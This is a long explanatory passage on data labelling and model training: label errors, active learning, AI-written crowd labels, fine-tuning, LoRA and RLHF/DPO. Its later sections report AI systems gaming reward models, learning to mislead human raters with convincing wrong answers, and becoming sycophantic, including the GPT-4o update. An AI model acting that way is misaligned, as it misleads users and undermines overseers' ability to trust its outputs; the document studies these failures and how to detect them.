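In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they estimated at least 6%. Researchers have since found much higher error rates in some tests of specialised work. BIRD tests whether a model can turn a question into a correct database query, and *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the examples in BIRD's development set contain errors. At that rate, BIRD's ranking cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

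Correcting labels doesn't always raise scores. In one comparison in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), corrected image labels turned 26% of a model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, even though many individual images had been scored wrongly.

Evidence is mixed on whether correcting bad labels changes how models rank. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting the labels on a set of difficult images hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. For database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction. A ranking is more likely to hold if the models' scores are far apart and the bad labels affect all the models about equally. A company choosing between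 two leading models that differ by a point can't rely on either condition.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

Random labelling errors do limited damage if there are enough examples. Suppose 8% of the labels in a task with two categories are flipped at random. Among 100 similar examples, about 92 still have the right label, so the model learns to favour the right category. It is less confident, though, and needs more data to learn the same rule. With only a few hundred examples, or after many passes over them, it may also memorise individual mistakes.

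Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more data only reinforces them. RVL-CDIP contains several hundred copies of a page reading "image not available online", most of them labelled as advertisements. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels.

The researchers also retrained models on the corrected labels and tested them on 1,002 documents from other sources. Seven models that use only the page image gained 10 to 16 points on these documents, but at most 4 points on RVL-CDIP's own test set. LayoutLMv3, which also uses text, rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of its gain came from handwritten pages. It recognised less than a third of them before retraining and 93% afterwards. A company that tests only on data from its original source could therefore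 miss most of the harm from bad labels.

Software can find some label errors by flagging examples where a trained model assigns high probability to a different label. This works when errors are rare and scattered. In RVL-CDIP, models trained on the faulty labels assigned high probability to those same labels, so the method failed and people had to read the documents.

### Labelling where the model is least sure

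Active learning is a way to get more from a small labelling budget. The team trains a model on a few labelled examples, runs it on the unlabelled ones, and asks people to label those with the least certain predictions. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. A common rule is to pick the examples with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the model's top two categories.

The number of labels that active learning saves varies widely. *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands* (2026) cites a project on Chinese power-company texts that needed about 60% fewer labels and kept accuracy above 90%. Hakimi and colleagues tried four selection rules on the TikTok comments, adding 50 labels in each of ten rounds, and none reliably beat random selection. They had already filtered the comments down to those about immigration, which may have left little for active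 learning to add. With little extra work, a team can test whether active learning helps by also labelling a random batch of the same size and comparing the models trained on each.

Examples chosen in this way cannot serve as an ordinary test set. Suppose a model is right on 97% of routine claims, which make up 90% of the total, and on 70% of unusual ones. Its true accuracy is 94.3%. If active learning picks so many unusual claims that they make up half the labelled set, the measured accuracy is 83.5%. The measured accuracy can also be too high, because active learning misses cases where the model is confident and wrong.

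Selecting hard cases also tends to select bad labels, because a model's correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times the label error rate of ImageNet.

A team can still choose test items deliberately if it corrects for the choice. It can divide the inputs into groups, label more items from the groups where results vary most, and weight each group's result by its real share of all inputs. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a method of this kind, which needed about 23% fewer labels than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. The saving is useful, but a random test set is simpler and harder to get wrong.

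### AI-written labels passed off as human

Online labellers can now ask a chatbot for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid online workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed an AI had written. They judged mostly by writing style and unusually fast work, neither of which proves that a worker used AI. A 2023 estimate was that 30–40% of workers on a writing task used AI.

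Direct observation gives a much lower figure. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study at some point, but they had used it on only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The busiest 5% of these users accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted work.

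The 1% figure could understate AI use in a labelling project, because most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see, and AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. Existing safeguards would catch little of this use. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly forbidding AI.

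*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a typical set of precautions. The researchers prohibited the use of AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of an item. They also included three items in every 30 that stated which answer to give, though a chatbot would probably pass that check. Because a few people do most of the cheating, it makes sense to track each labeller's speed, copying and accuracy on items with known answers across many tasks.

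AI-written labels can be good. Hakimi and colleagues openly used GPT-5.2 to label nearly 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human training labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the AI's labels did better on the human-labelled test set than those trained on the human labels, provided that GPT-5.2 had answered the same two questions as the people. A company that buys AI labels believing they are human overpays and cannot check how the AI was instructed. If it wanted people's opinions, the labels also don't record them. The risk is greatest in the test set, where a model similar to the one that wrote the labels may share its errors and score too high. It is therefore worth having known staff or specialists label the test items under supervision, even if an AI labels the training data.

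## Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning works in the same way whether the labelled answer is one category name or a page of text.

### One training step

The calculation has the same form as in pretraining. The model receives the question and the labelled answer up to a given position, and the program records the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token. The loss for the example is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

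loss = −Σ log p(token *t* of the answer | the question and answer tokens 1 to *t* − 1)

Teams usually leave the question's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

Suppose the label for a car-warranty claim is "replace rear tyre", and each word is one token. The figures below are illustrative.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
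|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| rear | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| tyre | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.59 |

To lower the loss, the program calculates its gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight separately. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, with the learning rate setting the step size. At each position, the upward push on the correct token's score equals one minus its probability, so here it is 0.75 for "rear" and 0.20 for "tyre". Most of the change therefore comes from tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

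In training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own output. If it writes "replace front" by mistake, the rest of its answer will be about the front tyre.

### Training 0.8% of the numbers

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the program has to store several extra numbers for each one. It usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model does, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by an AI company. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, avoids most of this cost. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

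*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the rank, which sets how thin the two matrices are, and α is a fixed scaling number. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so training changes 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

LoRA reduces arithmetic less than it reduces memory use, because the program still has to run the whole model. For this matrix, LoRA needs about 34 million multiplications per token, compared with 50 million for full training. The two thin matrices, together called an adapter, fit in a small file, so a company can keep one base model on a server and attach a different adapter for each department.

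### When full training does better

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized sets of examples, LoRA reached the same loss as full training in the same number of steps. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store and, in some tests, when each update averaged over many examples. It also did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and not to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights.

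Few companies will have enough labelled answers to use up an adapter's storage capacity. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 44 million parameters. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains roughly 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, the adapter could store the information in about 88 million tokens, while 10,000 answers of 300 tokens contain 3 million. The storage estimate comes from very long training on artificial data, so it is an upper limit.

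Larger datasets can still favour full training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full training on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or 20 billion tokens of raw text. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full training on both kinds of data. Rank 256 adapters matched full training on the question-and-answer pairs but not on the raw text.

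The supervised tests at Thinking Machines measured loss rather than accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately two small models, with 400 million weights each, classified users' prompts to an AI model as safe or unsafe. Full training beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. For one of the two models, they also chose both methods' learning rates by the same search, and the lead disappeared. The content of the example answers mattered more. Training LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4.0 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length added nothing.

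Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally. A team that switches method should therefore repeat all its tests.

### Choosing examples and settings

There is no general rule for how many examples a task needs. A team can check whether it has enough by training on a quarter, half and all of its examples. If accuracy still rises between half and all of them, more labels will probably help.

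Variety matters too, and examples on the same subject can be less useful than they seem. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on problems that shared the test problems' method of reasoning with training on problems that shared their topic. Across five models, training on the same method scored higher by an average of 7.5 points with 150 examples and 11.4 points with 450, though each setup was run only once. An insurer might similarly gain more from training on claims that need the same kind of judgement than on claims about the same product.

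The learning rate deserves the most attention of the numerical settings. A rate that is too high makes the updates overshoot and the loss jump around, while one that is too low barely changes the model. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recommends that teams with little computing power search for a good rate first and use a small or medium-sized batch (the number of examples per update). Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. A team that switches to LoRA without raising the rate may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

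Training typically takes one to five passes over the data. To decide when to stop, the team sets aside validation data, which are labelled examples that it uses neither for training nor for the final test. It saves copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals and keeps the one that does best on the validation data. Suppose the training loss over three passes is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, while the validation loss is 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1. By the third pass the model is overfitting, meaning it is fitting details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The team should probably keep the checkpoint from the second pass. It should also count right answers, because validation loss can rise while accuracy is still improving if the model becomes more confident in its few mistakes.

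Test prompts that also appear in the training data can hide overfitting. Alderete and colleagues found 219 such duplicates among the 1,964 test prompts in their public dataset and removed them before scoring. Comparisons can also mislead by chance, because the same settings produce a slightly different model on each run. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers who compared two methods using one run of each declared a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

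As with the Norwegian detector, good results on data like the training set may not carry over to other inputs. In the prompt-safety experiment, every trained classifier beat a general model with 8 billion weights on such data. But the classifiers raised false alarms on 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the general model.

### What a low loss implies

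A low loss on the training examples may mean only that the model has memorised them. A low loss on validation data is better evidence, because it means the model gives high probability to the answers labellers wrote for questions it has not seen. But it still does not measure accuracy, because the loss can be low even when the model gets the one important number in an answer wrong.

Suppose a 200-token answer about a medicine includes the dose as one token. Model A gives the right dose a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 199 tokens 0.99, so its total loss is 5.0. Model B gives every token 0.97, so its total loss is 6.1. Model A has the lower loss, but if it picks tokens according to their probabilities, it will write the right dose one time in twenty. A team should therefore score important facts separately.

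The lowest possible loss also depends on the labellers. If 70% of them would write "replace" and 30% "renew" for the same repair, the lowest possible average loss on that token is 0.61, which a model reaches by giving the words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even if "renew" is wrong. The ideal result of supervised fine-tuning is a model that gives each answer as often as the labellers do, including their mistakes, so an answer the model is likely to give can still be false.

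### Facts the model did not know

A labeller may write a correct answer that contains a fact the model never learned in pretraining. Training the model on that answer could teach it the fact, or teach it to state things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this experimentally.

They took questions with short factual answers, such as where a place is, and collected 170 answers to each one from Google's PaLM 2-S model. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

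The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Validation accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. The researchers fitted this relationship:

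accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

In this formula, *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. In the most extreme case, where the training set had only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on the best-known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. It was giving false answers to questions it could previously answer.

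The researchers also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8%, and it no longer fell with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the ordinary model. This trade-off is worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

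The original experiment used one model, but later work confirms the main effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak, but it stayed stable when they trained the models on known facts alone.

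New facts seem to do most of their damage by overwriting facts about things with similar names. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. At a million facts, the realistic names cut accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while the codes cut it by no more than 4. This is evidence against the 2024 study's suggestion that the model was learning a habit of answering without any basis, since all new facts should then do similar harm. If overwriting is the main cause, a company that teaches a model its new product range might damage what the model knows about older products with similar names.

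Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the loss of accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then trained the model further with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA did not protect the known facts. Updating only the attention layers protected them, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. This method could suit a company that wants to teach the model a new format and supplies its facts through retrieval.

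The total share of new facts is also a less reliable guide than the 2024 formula suggests. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to control which facts the model already knew. A small number of new facts did more harm when every example of that type, such as every university, was new than when some were familiar. Adding a few known facts late in training repaired much of the damage.

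For longer answers, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split training answers into separate claims and tested whether the model already knew each one. They then trained versions of the model on answers in which 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims were known, and asked each version for 500 short biographies. Evidence supported 51.8% of the claims made by the version trained only on known claims, 39.5% for the half-known version and 39.1% for the version trained on no known claims. Training on unknown claims therefore reduced accuracy in ordinary prose, and in this test half unknown claims reduced it about as much as all unknown claims. The most accurate version also refused 214 of the 500 requests, compared with 13 for the half-known version, and produced far fewer true statements in total.

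Before training, a team can apply these results without special software by asking the model each training question several times. If the model never produces a fact that the labelled answer needs, the team can put the fact in the prompt, remove it from the answer or replace the answer with "I don't know". The team should still keep some difficult examples, because in the 2024 experiment, training on facts the model sometimes got right gave better results than training on facts it always got right.

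### Two million warranty claims

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on a narrow task with plentiful data. The study used about 2 million past car-warranty claims from PCMI, a company that makes software for insurers and car manufacturers. In each claim, a technician had recorded the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. The model had to read the complaint and the cause and write the repair on one line in a fixed format.

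The researchers removed copied text and administrative notes, expanded abbreviations and corrected common misspellings. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight model, for one pass through the data, using LoRA with a rank of 32 on both attention and feed-forward layers. They compared it with three untrained set-ups on 200 human-checked claims. Human raters scored each usable output from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the recorded repair, and a score of at least 0.8 counted as correct. The last column here shows the usable share multiplied by the accuracy on usable outputs.

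| Model | Exact format | Usable output | Right, among usable outputs | Right, among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no format instructions | 0% | 8% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek with format instructions | 6.5% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-Instruct with format instructions | 86.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The fine-tuned model's biggest gain over its base model was in producing a usable line at all, whether or not the line was right. The base model tended to write out its reasoning, and the printed examples break off mid-sentence, so a higher length limit might have made some of its outputs usable. The base model's 56% accuracy is based on only 16 outputs, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 33% to 77%.

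Qwen-Instruct, a model of similar size that its makers had already trained to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. It nearly always gave a usable answer, so its 21-point gap with the fine-tuned model comes almost entirely from the content of the answers. Fine-tuning evidently taught the model something about how this industry handles claims. But the prompts for the models that weren't fine-tuned included no worked examples or similar past claims, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuning was the only way to close the gap.

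The fine-tuned model was right on 92% of the claims with the clearest records. The 81.5% figure is more relevant to a claims department, which also has to handle unclear claims.

In a larger test on 1,500 claims, the researchers used software to measure how similar each output was to the technician's text. The fine-tuned model passed their similarity threshold on 79.1% of claims, compared with 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.2% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model than GPT-5.2, passed on 65.6%. This suggests that the measure partly favours writing like a technician, which the fine-tuned model was trained to do. All the commercial models date from February 2026 or earlier.

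An AI judge flagged 81 of the 1,500 outputs. The researchers found that 23 of these named the wrong part, 17 left out a repair and 6 named the wrong action. The other 35 were equivalent answers or differed only in how specific they were. The judge probably missed many errors, because it flagged only 5.4% of outputs, while people had marked 18.5% of the smaller sample as wrong.

Claims for damaged tyre sidewalls show most clearly what the model learned. Under US safety guidance, such tyres generally need replacing, and technicians had recorded a repair in 4 of 2,953 cases. The fine-tuned model proposed one repair, compared with 262 from the DeepSeek model without fine-tuning but with format instructions, and 65 from Qwen-Instruct. Those two models perhaps proposed more repairs because the ordinary advice about punctures is to patch them. Mo and colleagues do not say whether they kept these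 claims out of the training data, so the fine-tuned model may have been trained on some of the answers.

Here, the technicians' habit agrees with the safety guidance. But the study counts an output as right if it matches what a technician recorded, whether or not the repair was necessary or fixed the car. If garages often replaced parts they could have repaired, outputs recommending the same replacements would still count as right.

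## Training on people's comparisons and ratings

Unlike imitating labelled answers, training on comparisons can in principle produce a model that writes better answers than the people who supply the data, because recognising the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whether the answers people approve of are also more accurate depends on what the raters could check.

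### From comparisons to a reward model

A team normally starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater marks the better one. The team then uses these choices to train a reward model, which is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for an answer.

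The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(first preferred) = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, which gives a 69% probability that the rater chooses the first answer. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.37 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

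Only the difference between the scores matters, so 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%. A reward model trained this way therefore has no score that means "correct". If both answers state the wrong dose and the rater has to pick one, the reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher. The scores also don't show how much raters disagree. They are the same whether every rater slightly prefers the first answer or 69% strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the second.

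### Raising the score while limiting drift

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The training maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted. It is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the answers the trained model writes. The number β sets the price of drift. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points of reward.

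The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the starting model writes, and its scores for very different answers are unreliable. The penalty also helps stop the model being trained from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The best possible result of this training has a known form:

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this formula, training can strongly amplify a mild preference. Suppose the answers that scored 1.2 and 0.4 were equally probable at the start. With β at 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.2 times as probable as the other. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 3,000 times as probable, although 31% of raters would have chosen the other.

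### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a team can skip the reward model. They solved the last equation for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is very expensive to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparisons can then train the language model directly. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

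loss = −log σ(β log[π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*)] − β log[π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*)])

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The starting model is part of the formula, so DPO needs no separate drift penalty.

DPO suits a team that has a fixed set of comparisons and little experience with reinforcement learning. The model doesn't have to write new answers during training, so a DPO run resembles supervised fine-tuning. In the original tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

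A separate reward model is worth the extra work if the team wants to score new answers as the language model changes, or to combine people's preferences with other signals, such as a length penalty or an automatic check. The team can also use the reward model without changing the language model's weights, through best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score.

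### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, and a language model trained against it will learn to exploit its errors. OpenAI researchers measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, because human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the gold model.

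The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in gold score followed

gain = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*), with *d* = √KL

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve. More comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Going over the same data four times didn't help, whereas four times as much data did. The drift penalty worked no better in these tests than stopping the training early.

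DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the standard and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift. They tested the dependence on *M* with a gold model of 70 billion weights, smaller reward models and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the results well, even when random noise reversed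 a third of the labels, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √log *M*, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by about 15%, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 by another 12%. The theory also implies that a team with few comparisons should allow little drift, because drift beyond roughly log *M* brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

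A company can look for the peak by having experts rate answers from several checkpoints, since the reward model's own score doesn't show where it is. But in all these experiments the gold model is right by definition, so they measure how far a trained model departs from its raters' opinions, which may be wrong.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters often overlook factual errors, especially in confident prose. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of online workers rate 900 texts for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

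In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to write in different styles. Workers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. These are the shares with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Marked by workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

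The workers judged the assertive texts most accurate and the cautious ones least accurate, the reverse of the researchers' order. The researchers' rates are rough, since only about 60 texts per style were checked, and the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to attribute to chance. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but evidently many did not. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to favour a confident tone.

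Asking raters to look for errors first seems to help. Workers who had just gone through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. However, scores for separate qualities are not fully independent. When the researchers showed workers an answer to a different question, its facts were no worse than usual, but the workers also marked it as less factual, apparently because a bad first impression affected all their scores.

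Hosking and colleagues also suggest training a group of knowledgeable raters. Experts are more likely to notice a wrong dose or a repealed law, but they may apply different standards of quality, as the psychiatrists' ratings of mental-health answers showed. They also need enough time, because an expert who spends one minute on a two-page answer will probably judge it by its style, as a non-expert would.

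### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. The researchers trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. For the stories, they tried a reward model built for the task and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code.

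The researchers then had people judge the model's answers from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
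| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed correctness. The story model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

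Later work has seriously weakened the story result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, at least 86% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models were not given the story, so they could not identify correct answers. Under these conditions, the language model could not learn to answer correctly.

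Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% (chance level) to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full text. They did not repeat the human study and retrained only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts, which may have affected that result less.

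Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that smaller companies often have to shorten texts and that real raters have no time to check a long document. But the original paper did not mention that the texts had been shortened and presented its set-up as standard practice, so the criticism seems fair. The experiment is better evidence about a particular mistake than about RLHF in general.

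Companies could easily make that mistake. If an insurer's raters compare two answers about a policy without opening the policy, they can only reward the answer that sounds better. The insurer can fix this by showing raters the relevant passage, giving them time to check it, and including the same passage in the reward model's input.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to favour answers that match the user's views, according to an analysis of existing comparisons cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Models trained on such choices can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, reward models often give too much weight to agreement and length and too little to factual correctness.

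A slight bias in the reward model can make the trained model agree with users' mistakes much more often. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and half of the starting model's answers agree with it. If the reward model scores those answers 0.2 higher than the others, it predicts that raters would prefer them 55% of the time. Training would then raise their share from 50% to 88%, according to the formula for the best possible result with β at 0.1.

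*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which then biases the model. It proposes a constraint that keeps training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stated views and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. But users are often right, so a company that tries this should check that the model still agrees with correct statements.

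The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

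The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. A small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it based on that result. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so this one partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase.

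OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. A company that trains on its own customers' ratings faces the same risk on a smaller scale. It needs at least one test that customers' approval cannot influence, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, including some in which the user states something false.

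### A reward model tuned on company preferences

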